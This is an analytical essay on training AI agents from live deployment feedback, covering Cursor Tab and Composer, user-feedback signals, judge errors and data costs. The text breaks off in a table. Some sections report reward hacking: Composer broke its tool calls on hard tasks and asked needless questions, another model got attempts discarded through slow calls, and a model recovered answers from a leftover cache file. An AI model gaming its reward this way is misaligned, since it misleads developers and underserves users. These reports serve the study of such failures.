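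Importance weights also don't help when recommendations change what people want. Lyft's ride-matching system, which Behdin and colleagues discuss, has a similar problem because each match moves a driver across town and changes which matches are possible next. In 2021 Lyft began continually updating the system's estimates from the outcomes of its matches, which brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. People who build ad models still worry about the feedback loop. *MTL-MHOL* (2026), a November paper on predicting purchases, lists it among the risks of deployment and recommends constant monitoring with periodic retraining or recalibration.

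### Cursor's Tab

Cursor's Tab model brought this way of learning to language models. It writes the suggested edit itself instead of choosing from a catalogue, but the programmer's response is as simple as a click: press the Tab key to accept, or keep typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they turned that response into a reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

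0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the edit and possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

An alternative is to filter the model's output without changing the model. In 2022 GitHub's rival product, Copilot, used a small separate model to hide low-scoring suggestions. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to learn when not to make a suggestion, since it already represented the code in detail. Tab's update cycle of one and a half to two hours keeps the data on-policy, and each cycle covers at least 25 million requests. GitHub develops its own edit suggestions more conventionally, training dozens of candidate models a month and testing them offline, then with its own engineers, and finally on a small share of live requests.

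The Tab model trained in this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but saw fewer bad ones. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, rejected suggestions fell by about 30%. This helps programmers concentrate, and it shows that the model learned when to make suggestions, but it doesn't necessarily show that the model learned to write better code.

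### The same conditions in a week-long task

Tab and the ad systems get an enormous amount of feedback, most of it within seconds or minutes. Everyone's feedback serves the same objective, and each mistake does little harm. An agent that works for a week on a customer's project has each of these advantages to a much lesser degree.

Ad systems can learn from purchases that come in 30 days late, because purchases from earlier clicks arrive every hour and the delays are regular enough to model. The age of the data is a harder problem than the delay, since frequent updates leave a week-old trajectory far off-policy. Correcting for this with importance weights works well for a single choice. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends YouTube's method to several steps, which requires multiplying the weights for all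 of them. If the new policy were just 1% more likely to take each of 2,000 actions, the combined weight would be about 440 million. Capping it at 20 would keep training stable but discard nearly all of the correction.

The difference in volume is even larger. A company with 100,000 agents working around the clock on such week-long projects would get 100,000 final verdicts a week, while Tab handles 2.8 billion requests in the same time. Each verdict is more useful than a keystroke in response to a Tab suggestion. Jackson and colleagues, who work on Cursor's Composer agent, also expect feedback on longer tasks to be clearer, because the user judges a finished result. Scoring individual edits gives the developer more data, but a customer can accept every edit and still be unhappy with the project.

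A shared objective lets a system combine millions of small signals, and Patel argues that every successful online learner so far has needed one. A recommender learns different things about different people, as Monolith does by keeping a separate entry for each user, but it always predicts what a person will click on or watch. Week-long projects have less in common. One customer wants a database moved without downtime and another wants a report that will satisfy a regulator, and a lesson from the first may be useless or wrong for the second. General habits such as testing before a change probably carry over, so agents could share some of what they learn.

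The hardest advantage to reproduce may be that mistakes do little harm. A bad suggestion in Tab wastes a moment of the user's attention. ByteDance calculated that if it saved its training state only once a day, a machine failure would wipe out a day of learning about 15,000 users every ten days. It saved once a day anyway, because the loss hardly affected the quality of its recommendations. An agent's mistake can waste a week or damage a customer's data, and releasing each update to a few customers first only reduces the number of people affected. High stakes also discourage experiments. YouTube could vary its recommendations for 5% of its users without measurable harm, but few customers would let an agent try an unusual way of moving their payments database to find out whether it works. The log then contains little except the agent's usual methods, so the developer can't tell whether another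 approach would have been better.

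## A coding agent retrained every few hours on its users' work

Composer handles larger tasks than Tab. It reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project, and the programmer then judges the work. Composer's retraining on users' responses, which Cursor described in March 2026, is the best-documented case of a language-model agent learning from live use.

### Simulation first

Cursor began the live loop with an agent that could already do coding work. It released Composer 1.5 on 9 February 2026, after scaling up its RL more than twentyfold, and by March it had tested live-trained versions of that model.

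For the next version, Composer 2, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor trained it further on a large body of code and then applied RL in copies of its own product. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5 and 44.2% for Composer 1.5. Cursor credits the gain over Kimi K2.5 to those two stages, neither of which used the live loop.

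To prepare Composer for long tasks, Cursor applies the final reward to the summaries it writes along the way as well as to its other work. If a summary leaves out a crucial fact and the attempt fails, summaries like it become less likely. To keep the model from wasting time, Cursor subtracts a penalty from the reward:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where x is a weighted count of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the first unit of effort costs 0.83 and the eleventh only 0.30. The model therefore learns to deal quickly with easy requests, but it can still afford hundreds of tool calls on a hard one.

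In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says that live training can improve a model only if it is already good enough for people to use. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs the model for Cursor during training, calls live training the "cherry on top". Live training does avoid one problem with simulation, where Cassano says the model can sometimes tell that its environment is fake and then behaves differently than it does in production.

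### The five-hour cycle

The live loop runs through Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model. In each cycle, software in the editor records how users respond to the model, and a data pipeline turns billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards. Training on these rewards updates all of the model's weights. Jackson and colleagues then run the new version through Cursor's test suites, including CursorBench, and release it if they find no significant regressions.

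Cursor keeps its reward formula secret. Cassano says only that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about a particular output. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz, April 2026) describes two measures that are probably among those signs. Cursor uses them to compare versions of its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and context. One is the share of the agent's code that remains in the codebase after a fixed time. The other comes from a language model that reads the user's reply. If the user moves on to the next feature, the work was probably fine, but if the user pastes in an error report, it probably wasn't.

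These signals are noisy, so each update needs many of them. Composer gets only one attempt at each real task, and users will more often be happy with a renamed variable than with a fix for an intermittent crash, however well the agent handles either. Suppose users keep 80% of edits and a new habit would raise this to 81.8%. To detect that difference with a margin of two standard errors, Cursor would need about 3,800 edits made with the habit and as many without it. If the habit matters in only one session in a hundred, Cursor would need about a hundred times as many sessions.

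Jackson and colleagues want the data to come from the current version, or a very recent one, partly because old data make it easier to push a change too far. If users found Composer's explanations too long, their responses to that version would favour shorter ones, and a developer who kept training on those responses would keep shortening the explanations. Only responses to a newer version could show that the explanations had become too terse.

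Cassano calls the live loop "pretty inefficient" because it takes very large steps on fully on-policy data and leaves processors idle for long periods. In simulated training, Cursor accepts slightly outdated data to keep its processors busy. Each simulated step takes 5 to 15 minutes, so 20 to 60 of them fit into the five hours the live loop needs to produce one new checkpoint.

### The measured gains

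Cursor evaluated live training of Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users over the same period. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell 10.3%.

If these are relative changes, an 80% persistence rate for edits would rise to 81.8%, or 18 more edits per thousand. If one request in ten had led to a complaint, there would be about three fewer complaints per thousand requests. A one-minute wait would shrink to 54 seconds. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, the number of users, the margin of error, or how many updates produced these gains. A 2% improvement after one day of updates would be much more impressive than the same improvement after a month.

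All three measures improved on real work, which is good evidence that the loop can improve a product but weaker evidence that Composer writes better code. The agent may instead be attempting fewer risky edits. If 800 of 1,000 edits persist, and the agent then stops making 50 risky edits, 23 of which would have persisted, 777 of 950 persist, which is also 81.8%. Latency would probably fall too, since an agent that attempts less finishes sooner. The drop in dissatisfied follow-ups counts against this explanation, because people who wanted those 50 edits would presumably have complained.

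The results provide even less evidence about skill at long tasks. Most of Composer's interactions were short, and an agent can learn to make edits that last without getting better at choosing designs that will still work after days of further development. A direct test would give the live-trained version and its predecessor the same set of day-long projects. Jackson and colleagues report no such comparison. They also don't report CursorBench scores from before and after live training, so any gain can't be compared with the 17-point difference between Composer 1.5 and Composer 2.

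### Two reward hacks

During live training, Composer also learned two forms of reward hacking, or ways to raise its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

The first involved broken tool calls. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a request in the correct form, or the call fails. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so an attempt containing one could never receive a negative reward.

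A simplified example shows how this could change the model's behaviour. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at a certain kind of hard task 20% of the time. A proper attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a discarded attempt has the same effect on the update as a reward of 0. Training therefore makes proper attempts at these tasks less likely, and broken calls become more likely because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. On easy tasks a proper attempt earns more than 0 on average, so the agent keeps attempting them properly. Composer ended up breaking its tool calls only on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, a proper attempt is the better choice again.

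The second hack was to ask needless questions. Part of Composer's reward depends on its edits, so code it didn't write couldn't lower that part. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but Composer began asking questions to put off risky edits, and a quirk in the reward function meant that it always benefited from asking more. If Cursor hadn't intervened, the agent's editing rate would have fallen steeply.

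Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, but it hasn't published the new formula. One possible remedy is to penalise questions. If a kept edit scores 1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0, editing has a higher expected reward than asking only when the chance of acceptance is above 50%. A penalty of 0.4 for asking lowers that threshold to 30%. Tab's reward is also 0 when it makes no suggestion, which makes sense because the programmer can keep typing, whereas an unnecessary question from Composer delays the bug fix a user asked for.

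Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. The model can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects data or calculates rewards, but users trying to get work done will object to the result, whereas a simulator would record a higher score. Jackson and colleagues treat each hack as a bug report on the training system. Their two cases show the bigger risk more clearly than the greater difficulty. Users had good reason to dislike broken calls and pointless questions, yet the reward favoured both until engineers changed it, so complaints correct the model only if the company measures them and gives them enough weight.

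Models also find hacks in simulated training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a codebase. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. Cursor also caught this with monitoring tools. Live training gives the model fewer chances to cheat this way, because the answer to a customer's unsolved bug usually isn't already in the codebase.

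### Longer tasks and later models

Cursor expected feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents worked alone for longer. Cassano said the company was shortening the cycle while it looked for stable training settings, and would later have to lengthen it for longer tasks.

If the average task grows from 20 minutes to eight hours and the same number of agents keep working, verdicts would arrive at one twenty-fourth of the previous rate, and a batch that used to take five hours to collect would take five days. If clearer verdicts let Cursor use batches a quarter of the size, each would still take 30 hours. Jackson and colleagues were also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. Training on real users suits this specialisation, but a single organisation produces far fewer responses than all of Cursor's users together, so large batches are harder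 to fill.

Cursor does not appear to have published results for either plan. Plushcap's *Cursor Blog*, an index of the company's posts, lists no title about real-time RL between late April and the end of October 2026. Cursor's announcements of later models focus on simulated training. For Composer 2.5, released in May, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. It also worked on credit assignment in rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Cursor inserted a short hint where the model had made a particular mistake, then trained the model to respond without the hint more like it did with the hint.

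Deployment data did go into the next model, but through slower, periodic retraining. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor and SpaceXAI, the AI unit of SpaceX, trained that model on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents. For the RL stage, large groups of agents built the practice environments, some of which would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. Patel had similarly predicted that coding agents would build the simulators for computer use.

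Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes more training on model-generated data and a wide range of RL tasks, with a focus on long-running agents. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports a longer RL run weighted towards problems that take many hours. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that the product is now called Grok Build.

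Cursor may still be running the live loop. It said in July that it would keep offering Composer 2.5, and since it won't discuss its reward formula, it might also keep quiet about a method that works. But the approach it has described publicly for tasks lasting many hours is more and longer practice before release.

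## What real work reveals about success and failure

Developers can seldom judge longer and less structured work as quickly as a Composer edit, so they have to infer success from the evidence the work leaves behind. That evidence takes five main forms.

| Signal | Usual delay | Coverage | Who can observe it | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checkable results, such as tests, merged code and completed payments | Seconds to days | High in software and transactions, low elsewhere | The agent and its developer | The check covers only part of the request |
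| User behaviour, such as keeping an edit, repeating a request or leaving | Minutes to weeks | Nearly every session | The company that runs the product | People keep work they haven't examined, or leave for unrelated reasons |
| Words | Usually the next message | Roughly a quarter to a half of turns in coding sessions | Anyone with access to the conversation | Users are polite, or don't know the result |
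| Ratings | Seconds | Often far below 1% of messages | The company that runs the product | Few people rate, and many of them rate the tone |
| Business outcomes, such as sales, renewals and returned goods | Weeks to years | Most customers, but few records link them to a session | The customer's own business | Many other causes affect the result |

### Tests and code that people keep

Tests are fast and inexpensive to run, but they can be wrong. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) studies coding tasks built from real changes on GitHub, in which a program passes or fails the model's patch. A weak test can pass a wrong patch, and a badly written one can reject a correct patch, for example because it treats a typo as the expected output. A model can also pass by finding the answer instead of working it out. About 60% of one Qwen model's attempts passed overall, compared with 72% of those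 in which it looked up the finished solution.

Customers usually request new features without providing tests. The agent often writes the tests itself, and if it has misunderstood the request, its tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding.

Merged code has at least satisfied a maintainer, and how long it lasts is another possible measure of success. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines from 215 projects and found that comparisons with human code can depend on the statistical method. When every line was treated as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses showed that people changed code by Devin, an autonomous coding agent, sooner than human code. Only 3 showed this after accounting for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together. A changed line isn't necessarily a bad one, since programmers also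 rewrite useful code to extend it.

Whether users keep an edit at all is a quicker signal. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. Users kept 59.4% of the agents' code in their commits, the versions they saved to the project. The share was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote practically all of the committed code, but that code introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code people wrote themselves. Baumann and colleagues warn that the higher share may partly reflect less scrutiny, in which case a reward for kept edits would favour work that nobody checks.

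### Words, ratings and silence

Users complain much more often than they praise. The Qwen Team had a language model label 535,737 rounds of conversation between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. After the opening requests, 76.6% of the engineers' messages were neutral about the previous answer, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Satisfied engineers mostly went on to the next request.

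A task can succeed even when the user complains along the way. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns, but a language model gave 87.5% of sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. Many of the complaints were corrections that led to an acceptable result.

Users can also explain in words what went wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers and asked models to repair them. A small model fixed 42.7% of the errors without feedback and 77.9% with it, while a larger one improved from 86.3% to 95.6%. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use self-distillation to update a model's weights from such feedback.

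Choosing which messages to learn from is harder. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where the larger model repaired the error with feedback but not without it, and had a stronger model compare the two revisions. The stronger model chose the repaired one 54.6% of the time, so a developer who used it to filter feedback would discard many useful corrections. In real conversations, 47.9% of the critical comments applied to everyone who asks the same question. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, for example, has mostly revealed a personal preference.

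Ratings are easier to interpret but much rarer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users seldom gave them to justified refusals. Training on hearts increased them by 28% in a live test but also made the chatbot gushier.

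The absence of a reaction reveals very little about whether an answer satisfied the user. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) models a copied answer as one that the user both liked and acted on. Suppose 80% of answers satisfy the user, and 5% of satisfied users copy theirs. Then 96% of answers get no reaction, and 79% of those were satisfactory. Labeling all the answers without a reaction as failures would mislabel most of the data, while labeling them as successes would mislabel about a fifth.

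Business outcomes come closest to what the customer wanted, but the agent's developer often has no record of them. In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, Tannenbaum (2026) examined 67 conversations in which someone asked for help with a purchase. In 49 of them the user never returned to the subject, and no user said whether they had bought anything. The sample is small and comes from a company that sells data on how brands appear in AI answers. Still, the problem is general. A shop knows what it sold and the chatbot's developer knows what the model recommended, but someone has to connect the two.

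### Why long tasks give so little feedback

Suppose a company launches an agent for projects that take about a month. After two weeks, the only projects that have ended are the unusually quick ones and those that customers have given up on. A developer who trains on these is using an unrepresentative sample.

The result of a typical project has many causes. The customer may have changed the specification, a colleague may have edited the agent's files, and a supplier may have missed a deadline. The customer also sees only part of the work. A financial report can look fine for a year before an auditor finds an error in it.

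The least satisfied users may leave no data. Sessions in the SWE-chat collection have an average success score of 73.2. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were abandoned and never entered the collection, and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 58.6.

Even a prompt and correct verdict carries little information. If an agent succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail result carries on average

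H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit when p is 50%, and drops to 0.72 bits at 20% and 0.14 bits at 2%. The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula. Picking out one faulty step among 2,000 takes about 11 bits, so even an ideal series of experiments would need at least 11 verdicts, and a customer's project supplies one.

Corrections carry much more information than verdicts of success or failure. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) compared the two kinds of feedback on 97 simulated banking tasks, using an agent that wrote itself notes after each attempt while its weights stayed fixed. Its success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent without notes when it received only a verdict, and 2.6 times when it also received the right sequence of actions after each failure. Tablan and colleagues sell the memory system they tested,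 and the agent attempted every task four times, so a correction nearly gave it the answer for its next attempt. Businesses do produce such corrections when an expert repairs an agent's work, but hardly anyone will write out how an agent should have run a month-long project.

### Learning every night from users' reactions

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when a model keeps learning from imperfect verdicts for weeks. It used two small models, with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. Each day, a model worked through 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to every attempt. Each night, a judge picked the attempts worth learning from, and a program used them to train an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the main weights stayed fixed. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulated "lives", lasting from 14 days to a year. Most took place in WebShop, a simulated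 online shop where the model must find and buy a product that fits a request. Regular exams on separate tasks gave a score from 0 to 100.

The judges differed in what they knew. An "oracle" knew the true result of each attempt. A stated-verdict rule knew which kind of reaction the simulated user had chosen, so it could never misread the wording. In other lives the model judged its own attempts, either with or without the user's comments. On day 14 the average scores were:

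- 63.2 with the oracle;
- 41.6 with the stated verdict;
- 27.0 with self-judgment alone;
- 23.1 with self-judgment plus the user's comments;
- 14.2 with no learning at all.

The self-judging models reached 55 and 45 after a week, then declined. Five more self-judging models, which also received input from the user, ran for a year and ended at an average of 5, whereas a model with the oracle stayed at 55 or above from day 14 on.

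Kongsilp also built a separate judge, a frozen 0.6B model that read the request and the user's reaction but never the work. Kongsilp paired the judge's second version with a more lifelike user. When the model being judged failed to buy a pair of loafers, for example, the user thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt full marks. Three of five lives trained on failures like this on the first night. They scored between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

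The third version first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result, and scores the reaction only if they have. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as approval, down from 15.8%. Four of its five lives scored 53–60 on day 14 but had fallen to 9–22 by day 60. At least 90% of their lessons were real successes, but there were only about two a day, compared with 20 or more for the oracle. Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open.

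Across 97 WebShop lives, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to score lower on day 14 (rank correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures to learn from. The first night gives cleaner evidence, since all the lives started at about the same level. Of 20 lives with the separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with a score of 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

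Kongsilp then moved to τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service in which success depends on a database that the customer can't see. One customer asked to cancel all their flights, thanked the agent and left, although the agent had not completed the task. The third judge read such thanks correctly, but 80% of the lessons it accepted were still failures. The 1.7B models' success rate on exam tasks fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. The rate for models with the oracle also fell, to 13%, but each group had three lives, so the gap between them could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where models with the oracle ended at 35% and the others averaged 2%.

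Both models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, and a larger one might judge its own work better. All the users were simulated. Kongsilp wrote the WebShop user and then designed the third judge with that user's polite farewells in mind. In WebShop, the models learned little more than to complete a purchase, which they did on 19% of exam tasks before training and 99% after two weeks with the oracle. A few bad lessons can probably undo such a habit more easily than they could undo a large model's knowledge of programming. The problem on τ²-bench depends less on model size, because a user's reaction can't include information the user doesn't have.

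### How judging errors add up

A judge that rarely approves failures can still fill the training data with them if failures are common. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts, and the judge accepts 30% of successes and 3% of failures, which is the false-accept rate Kongsilp aimed for. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge accepts 60 of the 200 successes and 24 of the 800 failures. About 71% of the lessons (60 of 84) are therefore sound. In general, if s is the agent's success rate, and the judge accepts a share a of successes and b of failures,

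sound share = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b).

If the agent succeeds only 5% of the time, 34% of the lessons the same judge produces are sound, so its lessons are worst on the hardest tasks. For 90% to be sound at the original success rate, the judge could accept no more than about 0.8% of failures, and a judge that strict usually rejects more successes as well.

Wrong verdicts also increase the amount of experience a developer needs. Suppose each verdict is wrong with probability e, whatever the true result. A method that succeeds with probability p will then appear to succeed with probability

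p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

If a fraction e of verdicts are wrong, the measured difference between two methods is the real difference multiplied by 1 − 2e. The number of episodes needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many. That is 1.6 times as many if 10% of verdicts are wrong, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. At 50%, the verdicts carry no information, so more data doesn't help. The approximation is best for methods that succeed about half the time. With a 20% success rate and 20% wrong verdicts, the true multiple is closer to 3.8.

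More data helps only if the errors are random. Before any training on τ²-bench's airline tasks, Kongsilp's judge found approval after 30% of failures but only 6% of successes, so collecting more such verdicts would make a developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### A medication assistant trained on pharmacists' logs

Another way to deal with scarce verdicts is to get more out of each conversation. At Alibaba, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, did this for an assistant that asks about symptoms and recommends over-the-counter medicines. They started from logs of pharmacists talking to patients. For each turn, a language model reads the rest of the conversation and lists what the pharmacist went on to find out. The assistant then proposes its own next question, which scores 1 if it targets something on the list, 0.5 if it is relevant but imprecise, and 0 otherwise.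 The assistant also has to decide whether to continue or stop. Apart from a term for format and length, its reward is

R = R_s(1 + βR_a),

where R_s is 1 if that decision matches the pharmacist's and 0 if not, R_a is the score for the question, and β sets how much the question matters. A good question therefore earns nothing if the assistant should have stopped. A conversation with five turns yields five rewards instead of one, and nobody has to simulate a patient.

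On a set of 2,000 conversations, this training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's share of precisely targeted questions from 13% to 41%, and the share of conversations it ended at the right point from 16% to 93%. Alibaba then deployed a larger model, trained on over 100 times as much data, in a service with thousands of users a day. In a four-week live test, the model obtained complete information 93% of the time, and 88% of its questions were good. Its conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as those of a parallel service staffed by people.

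The last figure is a measured business outcome, but it compares the assistant with the human service's historical data, not with the live test's control group, so differences in customers or season could explain part of it. A purchase also shows only that the customer accepted the advice. For example, someone who should have seen a doctor counts as a success if they buy the medicine.

The turn-by-turn reward has a similar gap because it measures agreement with the pharmacists, who usually finished in three to five turns. If a pharmacist forgot to ask about allergies, the assistant earns nothing extra for asking. Wei and colleagues suggest a penalty for ending a conversation without such a safety question. In the live service, human experts already review unclear cases, and the company uses their judgments to recalibrate the scoring and retrain the model.

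## How much deployment experience there is and what it costs beside training rollouts

Large AI companies' models process an enormous amount of text every day, but only a small part of it records long tasks that the company is allowed to train on and can judge. Learning from those tasks sometimes costs more than learning from simulated ones, even though customers pay for the attempts.

### From tokens to long tasks

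In Google's *Q3 earnings call* of October 2025, its chief executive reported over 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across all products. By May 2026 the total had passed 3.2 quadrillion, or more than 100 trillion a day, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Part of this total comes through Google's API, which lets other companies' software call its models. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, puts API traffic at nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, more than four times the level of a year earlier. Gemini 4 Neon alone, released on 18 November, had processed 100 trillion API tokens by 4 December, within 16 days of its release, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026).

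Industry-wide figures are rougher. Ronak Malde runs Trajectory, a start-up that trains agents on their own usage. In *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026), he estimates that all models together process hundreds of trillions of tokens a day. He gives no source, but Google's traffic alone makes the figure plausible. Patel also gives no source for the estimate that serving users takes 30–50% of a company's computing power.

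Token counts greatly overstate experience, because an agent rereads its context at every step. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps while its context grows steadily to 100,000 tokens. It reads 50,000 tokens per step on average, so it processes about 2 million tokens to produce a record of 100,000. At that rate, Neon's 100 trillion tokens would amount to at most 50 million tasks, and many API requests don't come from agents.

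Most agent work is also short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, measured from the user's message until the agent stops, lasted about 45 seconds. In early January 2026 only one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes, although that cutoff had nearly doubled in three months.

Users have since asked for much bigger pieces of work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, and used a language model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more of human work rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. Such requests could still be a small share of all requests, and an agent may finish a day of human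 work in much less than a day.

### Experience that developers can't use

AI companies don't have permission to train on everything their models do. In 2025, the standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google excluded paying business customers' data from training by default. Consumers' chats were generally available for training unless the user opted out. Companies revise these terms, and individual contracts can differ, but permission still varied between users in 2026. Johnston and colleagues estimated task length only from individual accounts that allowed training on their data.

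The exclusion of business data matters more for agents than for chatbots. In June 2026, Codex produced 63.3% of organisations' output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT, but only 16.5% of individuals'. Long, delegated work is therefore concentrated in the accounts least likely to permit training. It is also concentrated in relatively few firms. The top tenth of firms by AI use generate 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, according to OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work*, so a developer could gain a lot by getting permission from a few heavy-using firms.

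An AI company can get that permission most easily for its own employees' work. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had agents running for two and a half hours. For employees at the 99th percentile, the daily total was recently about 71 hours, because they ran several agents at once. This is probably some of the best data available for learning long tasks, but most of it comes from work at an AI company, so an agent trained on it would learn more about debugging training runs than about managing a warehouse.

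Privacy law also limits training on deployment data. European Union data protection rules require a company to have a legal basis for training on personal data, and they let people object or sometimes demand deletion. An agent that sorts a user's email also reads messages from people who never accepted the company's terms. Other records aren't kept long enough to train on. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a report on OpenAI's September conference, describes an option called Private Intelligence, which runs safety checks on customers' content without storing it.

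Even when a company is allowed to use the data, it may be unable to piece together a whole task from it. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, its own product, but has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. It can see that an API customer's agent edited a file, but not which project the edit belonged to or how that project ended. The outcome can be unclear in Claude Code too, because users interrupt the agent for different reasons. In 32% of interruptions they are correcting it or supplying missing technical context, while in 7% they have already received enough help.

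As a rough estimate, suppose that 60% of a million agent turns come from businesses that don't allow training. If half of the remaining 400,000 belong to people who have opted out, and a quarter of the other 200,000 end with a clear sign of success or failure, 50,000 are usable. At Anthropic's rate of one in a thousand, only 50 of these last longer than 45 minutes. The true number could be lower because long tasks are more common in business accounts, or higher because tasks have become longer since January.

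Even if only 50 in a million turns are usable and last over 45 minutes, the largest companies can still collect many of them. *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (三易生活, 2026) reports more than 35 million weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent products. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so 20 turns a week per user is a modest guess. At that rate, OpenAI would have 700 million turns a week, including about 35,000 usable ones of over 45 minutes. A company with a hundredth of the users would have about 350 such turns.

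### Comparing the costs

In a simulator, the developer pays for every attempt, the grading, and the engineers who build the environment. In deployment, the customer pays for the attempt, while the developer pays to record and score it and for any damage the agent does while learning.

A simulator's flaws can also distort what a model learns. In *Learning on the job: the future of post-training* (2026), Raymond Feng of Applied Compute, which trains custom models for businesses, describes a training run in which network problems caused about 10% of tool calls to fail. The model's responses kept getting shorter, although the reward didn't penalize length. If any failed call ruined an attempt, an attempt with five calls would have a 59% chance of avoiding a failed call and one with twenty calls only 12%, so training would favor shorter attempts.

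In another run, the company discarded attempts that ran out of time. The model learned to get its attempts at hard problems discarded by making many slow calls in quick succession, as Composer had done by making broken tool calls. Training inside a customer's real system avoids such copying errors, but Feng says it also provides less signal, partly because the agent can't repeat a conversation with the same customer.

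Suppose a simulated attempt costs $15 including grading, so a group of eight costs $120. A live session costs only $1 to record and score, but 30% of the verdicts are wrong, so the developer needs 1/(1 − 2 × 0.3)² = 6.25 times as many verdicts, or 50 live sessions, which cost $50. If learning on real work also costs customers an average of $2 per session and the developer compensates them, the total rises to $150 and simulation is cheaper.

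In general, if a simulated attempt costs s, a live session costs c to record and score and h in harm to customers, and a fraction e of live verdicts are wrong, live learning is cheaper when

c + h < s(1 − 2e)².

For simulated attempts at $15, this gives the following limits:

| Wrong live verdicts | Live sessions needed to match eight clean verdicts | Cost per live session at which the two sources break even |
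|---|---|---|
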